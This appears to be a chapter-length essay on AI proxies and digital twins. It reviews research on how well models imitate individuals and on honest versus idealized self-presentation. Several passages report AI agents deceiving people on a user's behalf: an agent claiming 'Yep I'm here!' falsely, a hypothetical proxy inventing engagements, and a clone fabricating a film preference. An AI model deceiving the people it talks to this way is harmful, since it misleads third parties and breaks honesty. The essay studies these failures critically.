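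Many of the same researchers then gave these twins a harder test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the participants back for 19 new studies, each with a plan registered in advance, and 1,784 of them took part between April and June 2025. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, with each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in the prompt. Peng and colleagues compared them with the same model given less information:

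| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the human's, as a share of the scale's range. If the human answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Because near misses score so high, even random answers reach 0.629. The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 is not statistically significant, so by this measure more than two hours of questions added almost nothing to what the model could predict from facts such as age, income and party.

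### How 85% and 0.20 can both be right

The 85% and the 0.20 measure different things, and reading only one of them could make a twin seem nearly as good as the person or useless. The 85% is how often a twin matches a person's answers, relative to how consistently people answer. A twin can get many of those matches just by knowing what most people say. In the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues, twins with only demographic information reached 71% on the same measure.

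The correlation of 0.20 measures how well the twins capture differences between people. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. If 90 out of 100 people would return a lost wallet, a model that predicts "return it" for everyone is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the ten who would keep it.

The reverse can also happen. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, which is off by one point each time. Twins given full information might answer 3 and 5. Those answers are just as inaccurate, but they correctly show which person feels less in control.

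The strength of a correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier interview study reported much higher correlations because it compared answers across questions for each person. A twin can score well on this measure by agreeing with statements that nearly everyone agrees with. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated correlations both across questions and across people for twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30 and no better than chance on about half of the tasks. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as in 2025.

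The questions also differed in difficulty. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about things that the twins' data didn't cover. Maya's proxy would face both kinds of question, but an unusual request from a friend is more like the harder kind.

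Newer models may not fix this. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. They then trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' answers to each new question, and its correlation was still below 0.29. So much of the problem seems to be that 500 answers to psychologists' questions contain little information about how someone will react to something new. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a related problem when models predict personality scores from people's writing. Their average error can be low because their predictions stay close to what is typical of the population.

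Choosing the right information may help more than collecting more of it. Zhang and Ma found that the questions most relevant to personality predicted people's personality scores nearly as well as the full set did. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4-nano could predict which products people would buy at given prices. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 62% when a short profile designed for that task replaced the whole survey. Ten questions about Maya's last ten invitations might help a proxy answer new ones better than a long personality test would.

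Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested a twin in conversation, which none of these surveys did. They built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors from ten years of messages, and had 20 of the author's friends and colleagues chat with it. When the real author was in the same chat, participants picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend was imitating the author instead, participants chose the system over the friend in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from guessing. The conversations were about emergencies such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so they tested whether the system sounded like the author and revealed little about whether it would make the same promises.

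### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five systematic differences between twins and the people they imitated. Each would cause a different problem in a proxy, and the late 2026 rerun by Park and colleagues suggests that some of the differences are easier to reduce than others.

The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of their own humans. A proxy with this fault would write to Maya's friends much as it would write to anyone's. In the rerun, twins given both interviews and survey answers agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so the twins from a newer model with richer data were at least closer to the individual.

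The twins also stereotyped people. Where they differed from the generic model, they moved towards what it would predict from demographics alone. Maya's proxy might turn down a motorcycling trip she would love, because few women of her age and income would want to go. The rerun was more encouraging here too, but only slightly, with the best twins agreeing with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic prediction.

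The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this unevenness representation bias. If two friends let their proxies plan a weekend together, the plan might suit the richer friend better because her proxy predicted her preferences more accurately. When Park and colleagues combined interviews and surveys, the accuracy gaps by education and income were no larger than the differences in how consistently people in those groups answered, but the gap by religious attendance grew.

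The fourth distortion is ideological. Compared with their humans, the twins trusted other people more, were more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. If a friend asked whether Maya minded having an AI notetaker on a call about his divorce, a proxy like this might be too quick to say she didn't. Evidence on party politics is mixed. Columbia University's DAPLab reports that richer descriptions of people led to more progressive answers, but Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in their rerun.

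Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, knowing more and reasoning better than the people they represented. Psychologists have long used misleading numbers to pull people's estimates up or down, for example of how many countries Africa has. Three of the models Zhang and Ma tested ignored the misleading number and gave the correct answer, 54, more than 90% of the time. People also tend to continue something because they have already paid for it, but five of the six models showed the reverse effect. If Maya had paid for a pottery course she no longer enjoyed, she would probably go anyway, while a hyper-rational proxy would tell her friend that she was free that evening. Richer self-descriptions didn't measurably reduce this distortion in the rerun.

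### What friends know better

A proxy that learned a self-description perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes. The psychologist Simine Vazire studied why other people sometimes know things about us that we don't. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, from 2018, tests Vazire's model, which builds on a grid that sorts traits into four groups: those known to both the person and others, only to the person, only to others, and to nobody.

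*Believing in one's abilities* (2022) summarises several studies that sorted abilities into these categories. Friends and other acquaintances often judged someone's verbal intelligence more accurately than the person did. People usually knew better than others how well they understood themselves and dealt with other people. Maya can probably tell her proxy how a crowded room makes her feel, but her friends may be better judges of how clearly she explains things.

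*Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* (2026) describes earlier research that found people agree more about traits that are easy to see and don't sound particularly good or bad, such as extraversion. That research also found that people's ratings of themselves matched their peers' ratings less well than the peers' ratings matched each other. So a proxy could trust "I'm talkative" more than "I'm considerate".

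In *Comparison of virtual reality development centers and 270-degree evaluations* (2026), mid-level managers completed simulated tasks, and their performance generally matched other people's ratings of them better than their own. Managers who rated themselves higher at managing people and tasks tended to do worse in those areas. The exception was cooperation, where the managers' own ratings matched their performance and their colleagues' didn't.

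A proxy can't easily tell which users to believe. *This Examined Life*, from 2013, found that people with more self-knowledge had better relationships, but self-knowledge was not significantly related to how intelligent others thought they were. A clever, articulate user could give her proxy a convincing but inaccurate description of herself.

These studies are about traits and abilities, and judging those well doesn't give a friend the right to decide what Maya wants. Her friend may know better than she does that she interrupts people, but she still decides whether the proxy accepts his invitation.

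### The pull towards acceptable answers

Language models add their own bias. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations when one answer was clearly more socially acceptable than another, and the twins seemed more likely than their humans to choose the acceptable one. The twins also reported using Netflix and TikTok less than their humans did. Zhang and Ma tested a vaccination scenario and found that 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused the vaccine in five of the models, compared with about 45% of people in typical studies. Part of that difference could come from better reasoning rather than a bias toward acceptable answers.

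Training models to be helpful assistants may be one reason they imitate individuals poorly. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark called Psych-201, whose creators found that post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond to users, systematically makes its behaviour less like people's. A model trained to be patient and polite, for example, may be bad at imitating someone who is neither.

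This bias could add to any flattery already in a user's self-description. If Maya writes that she is "a bit slow to reply but always there for my friends", she may be overstating the second part, and the model may then make her sound even more dependable. Her proxy would then present an idealized version of her that nobody chose. It wouldn't match her own ideal, because she likes to seem in demand and a model's usual manner is warm and available.

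To correct this, Maya would have to tell the proxy unflattering things, for example that she leaves messages from one old friend unread for a week because he always wants to talk about his boat. She is unlikely to put that in an "about me" box, but she might admit it to an interviewer who asked which messages she had been avoiding and why.

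## How far do people's public selves differ from their private ones?

People adjust what they show of themselves to suit whoever is watching. Maya does this when she leaves the friend with the boat out of her "about me" box, as she would at a party. If these adjustments are small, a proxy that represents who she is will write much the same messages as one that represents who she wants to appear to be, but if they are large, the choice between the two will affect nearly every message.

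### Playing to an audience

The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to the theatre in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). Hancock, Toma and Ellison, in *The Truth about Lying in Online Dating Profiles*, take from Goffman the idea that people edit themselves around others to make a good impression. A waiter who is gracious in the dining room, for example, may swear in the kitchen. But the cooks are an audience too, and he may swear partly to fit in with them, so his behaviour in the kitchen isn't necessarily closer to his real self.

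Goffman also distinguished the impression a person gives, mostly through what she says, from the impression she gives off without meaning to. If a guest says she is having a lovely time while looking at the clock, her host will probably trust the glance more than her words.

Maya is brisk with her boss, silly with her sister and patient with her difficult uncle. None of this is dishonest, and a proxy that wrote to her boss the way she writes to her sister would represent her badly. Even a proxy meant to represent who she is needs to know how she likes to come across to each person.

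### Actual, ideal and ought selves

In 1987 the psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguished three selves. The actual self is who a person believes she is, the ideal self is who she would like to be, and the ought self is who she thinks she has a duty to be. Higgins was mainly interested in how people feel when they fall short of the ideal or ought self. They tend to feel disappointed when they miss an ideal and guilty or worried when they fail in a duty.

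Maya cancels dinners (her actual self), wants to be sociable (her ideal self), and thinks she should visit her uncle on Sundays (her ought self). She could try to project any of these selves. But she also wants to seem in demand, and that image doesn't match any of the three, because she neither hopes to be overbooked nor thinks she should be.

Psychologists disagree about which self people try to show. In *e-Perceptions*, Vazire and Gosling tested Roy Baumeister's claim that people want their public image to match their ideal self. William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people also want others to see them as they see themselves, even if that view is unflattering. According to Costello (2020), in *Human And Computerized Personality Inferences From Digital Footprints On Twitter*, a 1989 study by Swann and colleagues showed that people want to be seen both ways but give priority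 to being seen as they see themselves. If Maya thinks she is hopeless at parties, she might be uneasy about a proxy that led people to expect a great talker.

People can often make a good impression just by choosing which true things to mention, so who they are and who they want to appear to be can be compatible. The two conflict when the image depends on a false statement, as when Maya's Saturday is empty and her proxy says she has two other commitments.

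### One profile, several audiences

A waiter can keep diners out of the kitchen, but someone with a social media profile shows the same page to her boss, her sister and a man she went out with twice. Researchers call this context collapse. Costello cites danah boyd and Bernie Hogan, who both note that a public post has an almost unlimited audience, including people who find it years later.

Hogan suggests that people consider both those they want to impress and those who might object, then post what the likely objectors can accept. On this account, a public profile may differ from its owner mostly by leaving things out. A proxy based on Maya's profile might not reflect her sense of humor, because she doesn't post jokes that are unsuitable for her boss.

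### What strangers learn from a profile

As Costello recounts, the psychologist Mitja Back and colleagues (2010) tested whether social network profiles show people as they are or as they would like to be. They collected the profiles of 236 people aged 17 to 22, 133 of them on Facebook in the United States and the rest on two similar German sites. They saved each profile before mentioning social networks to its owner, so that no one could edit it first. Nine or ten students who didn't know the owners then looked at each profile and rated its owner's personality.

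Back and colleagues compared these ratings with two descriptions of each owner. The first, of the owner's actual personality, combined a self-report with reports from four friends for the Americans, and two self-report questionnaires for the Germans. For the second, owners answered similar questions but were told to "describe yourself as you ideally would like to be".

The strangers' average ratings correlated with actual personality at 0.41 for openness to experience, 0.39 for extraversion, 0.27 for conscientiousness and 0.22 for agreeableness. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Only the correlation for neuroticism, 0.13, was not statistically significant.

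Measuring idealization took another step, because people's ideal selves partly resemble their actual selves. Someone who is open to new ideas also tends to want to be, so a stranger who correctly notices her openness will seem to have noticed her ideal as well. Back and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after allowing for a third:

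(r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between owners' ideal selves and strangers' ratings, r₂ is the correlation between owners' actual personalities and strangers' ratings, and r₃ is the correlation between owners' ideal and actual selves. For openness, r₁ was 0.24, r₂ was 0.41 and r₃ was 0.33. The partial correlation formula gives about 0.12 from these rounded figures, and Back and colleagues report 0.11, so more than half of the apparent idealization reflected owners' actual personalities. The partial correlations for the other four traits ranged from −0.02 to 0.11, and none of the five was significant.

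This is good evidence that profiles aren't mostly fantasy, but it doesn't rule out some idealization. With 236 people, a result of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.23. The profile owners were young, many were students, and they were using early versions of these sites.

The accuracy measure also relied heavily on what people said about themselves. If a user wrongly believes she is warm and her profile gives the same impression, the profile can still count as accurate. A correlation also depends on how people compare with each other, so it would stay the same if every profile made its owner look slightly nicer than she was.

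Nor did the study ask owners what image they wanted to project, so it would have missed Maya's efforts to seem busy.

### When the owner controls the page

Back and colleagues suggest two reasons why profiles stay fairly honest. Owners can't easily control some of the information on their profiles, such as what friends post there. Friends also see what owners say about themselves and can challenge it, even if only by teasing them. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

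An earlier study by Vazire and Gosling gives some indirect evidence. They had 11 students judge the owners of 89 personal websites. They distinguish identity claims, which are deliberate signals about oneself (such as a poster of Einstein), from behavioural residue, which is the traces that behaviour leaves by accident (such as a disorganized CD collection). Personal websites consist almost entirely of identity claims, because their owners decide almost everything that appears on them.

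The students' impressions were still accurate, with an average correlation of 0.42 with a combination of self-reports and reports from people who knew the authors. But this time the ideal self showed through as well. The table gives the relationship between strangers' ratings and each description of the owner, after allowing for the other description. (The website figures are regression coefficients, which are similar to partial correlations but not identical.)

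| Trait | Network profiles: actual self | Network profiles: ideal self | Websites: actual self | Websites: ideal self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Agreeableness | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.67 | −0.07 |

Among the ideal-self figures, only those for extraversion and agreeableness on websites are statistically significant. Strangers' impressions of how agreeable website authors were came closer to the authors' ideal selves than to their actual ones. This fits the idea that profiles are more accurate when friends can post on them, since it is easy to claim to be warm and outgoing when nobody else can post on the page. But the difference between the two studies could have other causes, because the website authors were also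 older, averaging 31, and mostly men, and only 79 of them described their ideal selves.

### Height, weight and age

Height, weight and age are easier to check than personality. Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008), in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, invited 80 online daters in New York to a laboratory, measured their height and weight, read their ages off their driving licences, and compared the results with their dating profiles.

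At least one of height, weight and age was wrong in 81% of the dating profiles. Toma and colleagues ignored differences of up to half an inch in height and five pounds in weight, but about 60% of people had still misstated their weight and 48% their height. Only 19% had given the wrong age. Men tended to overstate their height and women to understate their weight. The daters mostly knew their profiles were inaccurate, since those whose profiles were further from the truth also rated them as less accurate.

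Most of the lies were small. The average error was about three-quarters of an inch in height, nine pounds in weight and half a year in age, though one height was off by three inches and one weight by 35 pounds. Profile figures and gender together accounted for about 95% of the variation in people's true measurements. So a reader of these profiles could have told the taller daters from the shorter ones quite reliably, even though nearly half the stated heights were wrong.

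That helps reconcile this study with the one on Facebook profiles. Strangers can form a roughly correct idea of how people differ even if most people flatter themselves a little. A proxy could likewise make every user sound slightly more fun than she is.

Toma and colleagues attribute the pattern to competing pressures. Daters have rivals and time to edit their profiles, but they also hope to meet the reader, who will notice if they are much shorter than they said. Photographs allow more latitude, and daters rated them the least accurate part of their profiles. In *Putting your best face forward*, Hancock and Toma (2009) found that women's photographs were less accurate than men's and more likely to be old, retouched or professionally taken.

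The daters' answers also bear on whether friends keep people honest. On average, about seven people they knew were aware of their profile. Daters whose profiles were known to more acquaintances rated their photographs as more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41, but there was no such relationship for the other parts of the profile. This is modest support at best for the idea that friends keep people honest, because the daters were judging their own accuracy and honest people may be more willing to tell their friends that they are dating online.

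### False selves and photographs

Asking people directly whether they are fake online gives a similar picture. Gil-Or, Levi-Belz and Turel (2015), in *The “Facebook-self”*, had 258 Israeli students rate how well 21 statements about false self-presentation on Facebook described them. The average score was 2.32 out of 5, and 7.5% of people scored above the midpoint of 3. Those with low self-esteem tended to score higher. (Whether idealized posting is bad for people is a separate question.)

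Some of these statements have little to do with making oneself look better. For example, "I cannot express my opinions to others on Facebook" could describe someone who keeps quiet about politics because her aunt reads her posts. A high score may partly reflect context collapse, in which different audiences see the same posts. People may also be reluctant to admit being fake, so the scores could be too low.

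Caring about one's image is different from misrepresenting oneself. In *Focus on Self-Presentation on Social Media across Sociodemographic Variables, Lifestyles, and Personalities*, Hjetland, Finserås and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,023 Norwegian high school pupils and classed 25% as highly focused on self-presentation. Nearly everyone in this group cared at least somewhat about getting likes. The researchers dropped the statement "It's easier to be myself on social media" from their scale because it was only weakly related to the other questions, so the pupils who wanted likes were not simply the ones who felt unable to be themselves.

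Instagram might be particularly likely to encourage false images, because it revolves around photographs and many accounts are open to strangers. Harris and Bardey (2019), in *Do Instagram Profiles Accurately Portray Personality?*, argue that people are less accountable to an audience they will never meet. They found that Instagram users rated their own personalities differently from how observers rated them, but they studied only four account holders, all young women.

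Osterholz, Mosel and Egloff (2022), in *#Insta personality*, used a much larger sample, with 100 strangers judging screenshots of 102 German users' Instagram accounts. Correlations between the strangers' average ratings and the users' personalities ranged from 0.25 for conscientiousness to 0.44 for extraversion, much as on older platforms. Osterholz and colleagues didn't compare these impressions with users' ideal selves, so they can't say how much users idealized themselves.

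They did find that some kinds of post could mislead. Strangers thought that users who posted more self-promotional pictures that focused on their appearance had higher self-esteem (a correlation of 0.63). But posting these pictures had a correlation of only 0.09 with self-esteem as reported by the users and an acquaintance. So a proxy could make a user seem confident by choosing the right details, without saying anything false.

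### What keeps a proxy honest in private?

These studies are mostly about public pages, while a proxy often has private conversations. Gil-Or and colleagues exclude one-to-one messages from what they call the Facebook-self because those messages usually aren't public. Some evidence suggests that people are fairly honest in private messages. A researcher writing in Time reports that only 7% of messages in a sample from dating apps were rated false. Most of the lies concerned self-presentation or availability, such as blaming a dead phone for a late reply to avoid seeming too keen. Maya tells this kind of lie when she pretends to be busy on Saturday.

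People wrote those messages themselves, though, and some checks on honesty would be weaker with a proxy. If Maya's proxy falsely tells a possible date that she gives a dinner party every week, none of her friends will see the message and challenge it. Accidental clues will be scarcer too. Costello imagines someone who wants to seem conscientious but can't stop making typos. A proxy can spell perfectly for a careless user, or add typos to sound like her. The other person may also have only text to go on. Neuroscience News reports Cornell University research in which people judged Facebook users more accurately when their posts included multimedia content.

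A proxy's conversations would still leave a written record, which may even be more complete. Toma and colleagues mention that some daters save early messages and compare them with later ones to catch lies. But this only exposes contradictions, which a proxy with a good memory could avoid indefinitely. Toma and colleagues also list the stress and effort of keeping up a false image among the reasons people mostly stay honest, and a proxy would remove most of that effort.

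People may also restrain themselves when nobody can catch them. Toma and colleagues cite experiments by Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely in which people who could cheat without risk still cheated only a little. Mazar and Ariely argue that a bigger lie would force people to think of themselves as dishonest. Maya might feel less dishonest about a sentence she never typed, and she won't feel anything about it if she doesn't read the conversation.

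The prospect of meeting is probably the strongest check that remains. If the date goes well, he will eventually ask when the next dinner party is. This check works on people because they can imagine the embarrassment, but a proxy has to be instructed or trained to take it into account. The agent sent "Yep I'm here!" when the buyer was standing outside Matt Robb's building and was about to discover that it was false. The check also doesn't apply to conversations that never lead to a meeting, such as when a proxy turns someone down after a few messages.

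A proxy also reverses context collapse, because it can tell each person something different without the others seeing it. It can tell the old friend that Maya is busy, her sister that she is free, and a date that she just got back from Portugal. The old friend could still learn the truth by asking Maya's sister, but the date doesn't know anyone to ask.

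## Which version of themselves do people choose for a proxy?

A user who could have a flattering proxy might still prefer an accurate one. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) came close to offering people this choice in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*. They gave each of 20 employees at one large organization an AI-written profile of their communication at work, then had them compare replies that drew on the profile with replies that didn't.

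### From 90 days of messages to a profile

ASPECT, the system that writes the profiles, uses a questionnaire called the Communication Styles Inventory. Its 92 statements, such as "I always have a lot to say", measure 23 traits, such as talkativeness and humour, which are grouped into six dimensions, including expressiveness, preciseness and verbal aggressiveness. People normally fill in the questionnaire about themselves, but ASPECT has a language model read a person's messages and fill it in for them.

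Each participant exported the last 90 days of their meeting transcripts, group chats and direct messages, and processed them on their own laptop. ASPECT splits these records into batches and has the model read them for one trait at a time, so it looks for the same behaviour throughout instead of forming a general impression. For humour, for example, it picks out two to five moments in a batch when the person was being funny. For each moment, it saves a few lines of the conversation and a note about the situation.

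The model then uses the evidence it collected for that trait to rate how well each statement describes the person, from 1 to 5, and writes a short reason. If it gives someone a 4 for "I sometimes toss bizarre ideas into a group discussion", they can read the conversations behind the rating and decide whether their ideas were bizarre. When the model finds no evidence of a trait, ASPECT assigns a low rating by default.

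The participants also rated themselves on the 92 statements, considering only how they communicate at work. This gave Shang and colleagues 1,840 pairs of ratings. The participants then looked at both sets side by side, with large disagreements marked in red, and discussed each trait.

### A flattering profile

The two ratings matched exactly only 24% of the time and differed by 1.39 points on average. The model was better at judging which of a person's traits were strongest, and its ratings across the six dimensions typically had a correlation of 0.72 with the person's own. But as with digital twins, this kind of correlation is easier to achieve, because most people at work are probably more precise than aggressive. The model was much worse at telling people apart. Its ranking of the 20 participants had a correlation with their own ratings of 0.48 for expressiveness, 0.18 for preciseness,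 and near zero for many of the narrower traits.

Many of the errors were flattering. The model rated people 1.69 points higher for preciseness than they rated themselves and 0.99 points higher for expressiveness, but 0.40 points lower for verbal aggressiveness. The average error for preciseness, ignoring direction, was also 1.69 points, so the model must have rated practically everyone as more precise than they rated themselves.

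Shang and colleagues give two reasons for these biases. People edit their messages at work, so almost anyone will look careful and well organized in them. The low default rating also makes people seem free of any fault that leaves no trace in their messages. A lack of angry messages is some evidence that a person is calm, but someone who argues only by phone would also leave no angry messages. The participants may also have been too hard on themselves. Ratings from their colleagues might have settled this, but the study had none.

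In 411 reviews of individual traits, participants agreed with the model 141 times and rejected its rating 142 times. They adopted its rating in 31 cases and settled on something in between in 42, so they revised their opinion of themselves about 18% of the time. The other 55 reviews led to no clear decision. (The paper elsewhere mentions 99 compromises, but only 42 fits with the other categories.)

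One participant said they didn't often make other people laugh, but changed their mind when the model produced examples. Another realized they talked more than they had thought. Shang and colleagues take such revisions as a sign that people's self-ratings were biased. Some probably were, but a few of the revisions were also pleasant to make. Two participants decided they were better organized or clearer than they had thought. A model that overrates nearly everyone's preciseness and supports its ratings with quotations could easily persuade people of that.

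Participants often had good reasons for rejecting a rating. The model mistook a sarcastic remark for sentimentality, and it attributed other people's comments to the participant who hosted the meeting. It also missed anything people said in person or before the recording started. One participant pointed out that any teammate would have looked dominant in the same meetings.

### Not an exact likeness

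Some disagreements were mainly about self-presentation rather than accuracy. One participant accepted that their messages were well structured, but said that this took effort and was "about how I want to be presented". Another participant's messages correctly showed them to be sentimental and worried, but they wanted to seem less so at work.

A proxy that copied the careful writer's messages would already project the image that writer wanted, but copying the worrier's messages would reveal something the worrier would rather hide.

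Shang and colleagues report that many participants wanted a digital representation that was not exactly like them and would want to hide part of themselves at work. The paper gives no count of these participants. They were also commenting on a profile, so none had to decide what a proxy should send to a colleague who might later find out they were worried.

### Choosing between replies

Shang and colleagues next tested whether the profiles could produce replies that people would recognize as their own. They wrote ten workplace situations, such as answering a colleague who questions your approach, and filled in details from each participant's recent work. A model then wrote three replies to each situation, each using a different amount of information. Participants ranked the three replies and rated how well each matched them, without knowing how the model had produced it. This gave 600 ratings.

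| What the model had besides the situation | Ranked first | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A style description from ASPECT's ratings, plus excerpts from the person's messages | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 3.33 |
| Nothing | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | 3.09 |
| A style description from the person's own ratings | 50 of 200 (25.0%) | 2.95 |

Replies based on 90 days of a person's messages ranked significantly higher than those based on self-report. They also ranked higher than generic replies from a model that knew nothing about the person, but that difference was not significant. In the ratings, the message-based replies averaged only 0.24 points higher than the generic ones for likeness to the person, a narrowly significant difference.

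The comparison with self-report was also uneven, because only the message-based replies used excerpts. The excerpts may have supplied facts as well as style, since one participant praised replies that were "very specific about what we would actually do". Shang and colleagues could have tested whether the model's judgements or the raw messages made the difference by adding a fourth reply that combined people's own ratings with the excerpts. They also used the profiles from before participants reviewed them, so the results can't show whether the corrections would have helped.

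People disagreed about what made a good reply. Based on their combined rankings and ratings, ten participants preferred the message-based replies, four the generic ones and two the self-report ones, while four had no clear preference. Many chose the replies that sounded most like them. But one of the two who preferred the self-report replies spoke of the "corporate thing to do", and the other liked how well the replies suited a leader. These two seem to have chosen the image they wanted to project, even though they were asked to judge how much the replies sounded like them.

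The type of message may matter too. The message-based replies did best for giving a short progress update and planning a new project with a manager, while the generic replies did best for handling a last-minute schedule change and planning a team celebration. Only 20 people chose in each situation, so this pattern could easily disappear in a larger study. If it held, Maya might want a proxy that knows her well for work emails and a fairly bland one for dinner invitations.

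Nobody received these replies, so the participants risked nothing by choosing one, whereas Maya's boss would remember an odd message. The participants also tended to have technical jobs and be comfortable with AI, and they were judging messages to colleagues. They might have wanted something quite different in messages to their families.

### Why a near miss can feel worse

One participant who preferred the generic replies said a personalized one was "the wrong personal" and made them deeply uncomfortable. They compared the replies to Halloween masks, saying they could happily wear a generic one that didn't fit, but not one "molded improperly to my face".

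A generic reply implies little about the user. If Maya's proxy writes "Thanks, I'll check and get back to you", she may find it dull, but she won't feel misdescribed. If it adds three exclamation marks and a joke about wine because she once made one, it presents her as someone who always jokes about wine. Her friend may assume the joke is hers, so Maya is the person most likely to notice the mistake.

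*Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with clones that talk to their own users. In the experiment, 180 people chatted with a mental health chatbot. For 60 of them, it was a generic counsellor. For the other 120, it imitated their writing style and posed as their future self. Overall, the clones were no more engaging than the counsellor. But the roughly 53% of clone users who found the imitation at least moderately believable scored about 25 on a measure of engagement, compared with 23.4 for people who talked to the counsellor. The published averages imply that clone users who didn't find the imitation believable scored only about 19.3.

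This doesn't prove that a bad likeness puts people off, because the researchers couldn't assign people at random to believe in their clones. Those who believed may have liked chatbots more anyway. But the comments suggest that a poor likeness was part of the problem. One participant said the clone was obviously not them because it didn't know about experiences they'd had. A clone can also fail by being too good, as another participant had trouble believing that they could ever become so wise and centred.

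### Wanting an "elevated" self

People can like a version of themselves that they know is inaccurate. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants had an AI tool rewrite their own words from a more constructive perspective. They rated the rewrite as less like their current self (by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale) but more like the self they aspired to be. If Maya's proxy shows her a draft and asks "Does this sound like you?", her answer may depend on which self she has in mind.

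For *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026), Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health experts and six potential users about chatbots that would support users by imitating them. Several of the potential users didn't want an exact copy. One wanted an "elevated version of myself" who would be smarter but still emotionally intelligent, and another wanted "a person that I want to become". One expert objected to perfect copies because they would reproduce the user's insecurities and fears. *AI Twin* (2026) applies a similar idea to English learners, giving them a clone that represents the fluent, confident speaker they hope to become.

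These clones talk only to their own users, so they are more like coaches than proxies. Someone who likes hearing a fluent English version of herself in private may not want it to take her phone calls. The six potential users, who were 22 on average, were also responding to imagined scenarios. An elevated self may be more appealing to imagine than to chat with, and one participant in the earlier experiment couldn't believe in theirs when they chatted with it.

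In *Beyond Authenticity*, Li, Wu and colleagues studied clones that would talk to other people. Five researchers who had lived far from their families talked to an avatar and imagined using one to keep in touch with relatives. Several preferred an idealized or supportive version of themselves, and one wanted the avatar to "report good news and hide bad news" so that their parents wouldn't worry. But the participants were uneasy when the avatar said things they wouldn't say, and they hesitated to let it handle conflicts or serious family matters. The avatar looked and sounded like the paper's lead author, so the study could reveal little about how people would react to an idealized likeness of themselves.

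Other people have asked for an exact likeness. *AI-Mediated Self* describes a study of AI tools for responding to online hate, in which participants wanted a system that could "write a response EXACTLY LIKE I WOULD". People taking a moral stand in public may care a great deal that the words are their own, while people reassuring their parents may care more about the effect. If so, the same user could want an accurate proxy for one conversation and an idealized one for the next.

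### Growing to resemble the clone

In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about clones that would act for them online. The researchers illustrated eight ideas, including a clone that turns down invitations and one that comments on friends' posts. Fourteen participants considered the ideas as potential clone owners. Six of them then supplied 100 messages each, which the researchers used to build a chatbot for each person. Each of the six recruited three friends to chat with the resulting chatbot for five minutes.

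Participants expected to start behaving more like their clones, for two reasons. An owner might learn from a clone that handled a conversation well, and one participant thought this would count as personal growth if people picked up only traits "that you wanted to work on anyways". People used to the clone would also expect its owner to behave the same way, and one participant wondered whether they would still be themselves or would be trying to seem as polished as their clone.

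Suppose Maya's proxy sends her old friend warm, prompt replies for a year. She may feel she has to be warm and prompt when she writes to him herself, and her new messages would then make the proxy look accurate. A developer who compared her messages with the proxy's would have trouble telling whether the proxy had learned from Maya or she had changed to match it. This is still a prediction, because the participants had seen sketches and, in some cases, transcripts of short chats, but none had lived with a clone long enough to find out whether it changed them.

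The friends who chatted with the clones knew the owners well enough to notice that the clones could be too friendly or enthusiastic. One said they felt "catfished", as if someone had lured them with a false identity. Another caught a clone inventing an answer when it named *The Room* as the worst film its owner had ever watched, because the friend knew that the owner had never watched it. Participants thought they would be more likely to trust a clone's portrayal of someone they didn't know well, so a possible date might not notice that Maya's proxy was friendlier than she is.

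The owners hadn't asked for this enthusiasm, which Liu and colleagues describe as common in language models. A developer could wrongly conclude that users who don't complain about it prefer it. Some owners also worried that a clone would use the wrong version of them, for example by writing to a new colleague as they would to a childhood friend.

### A friendlier Peter Singer

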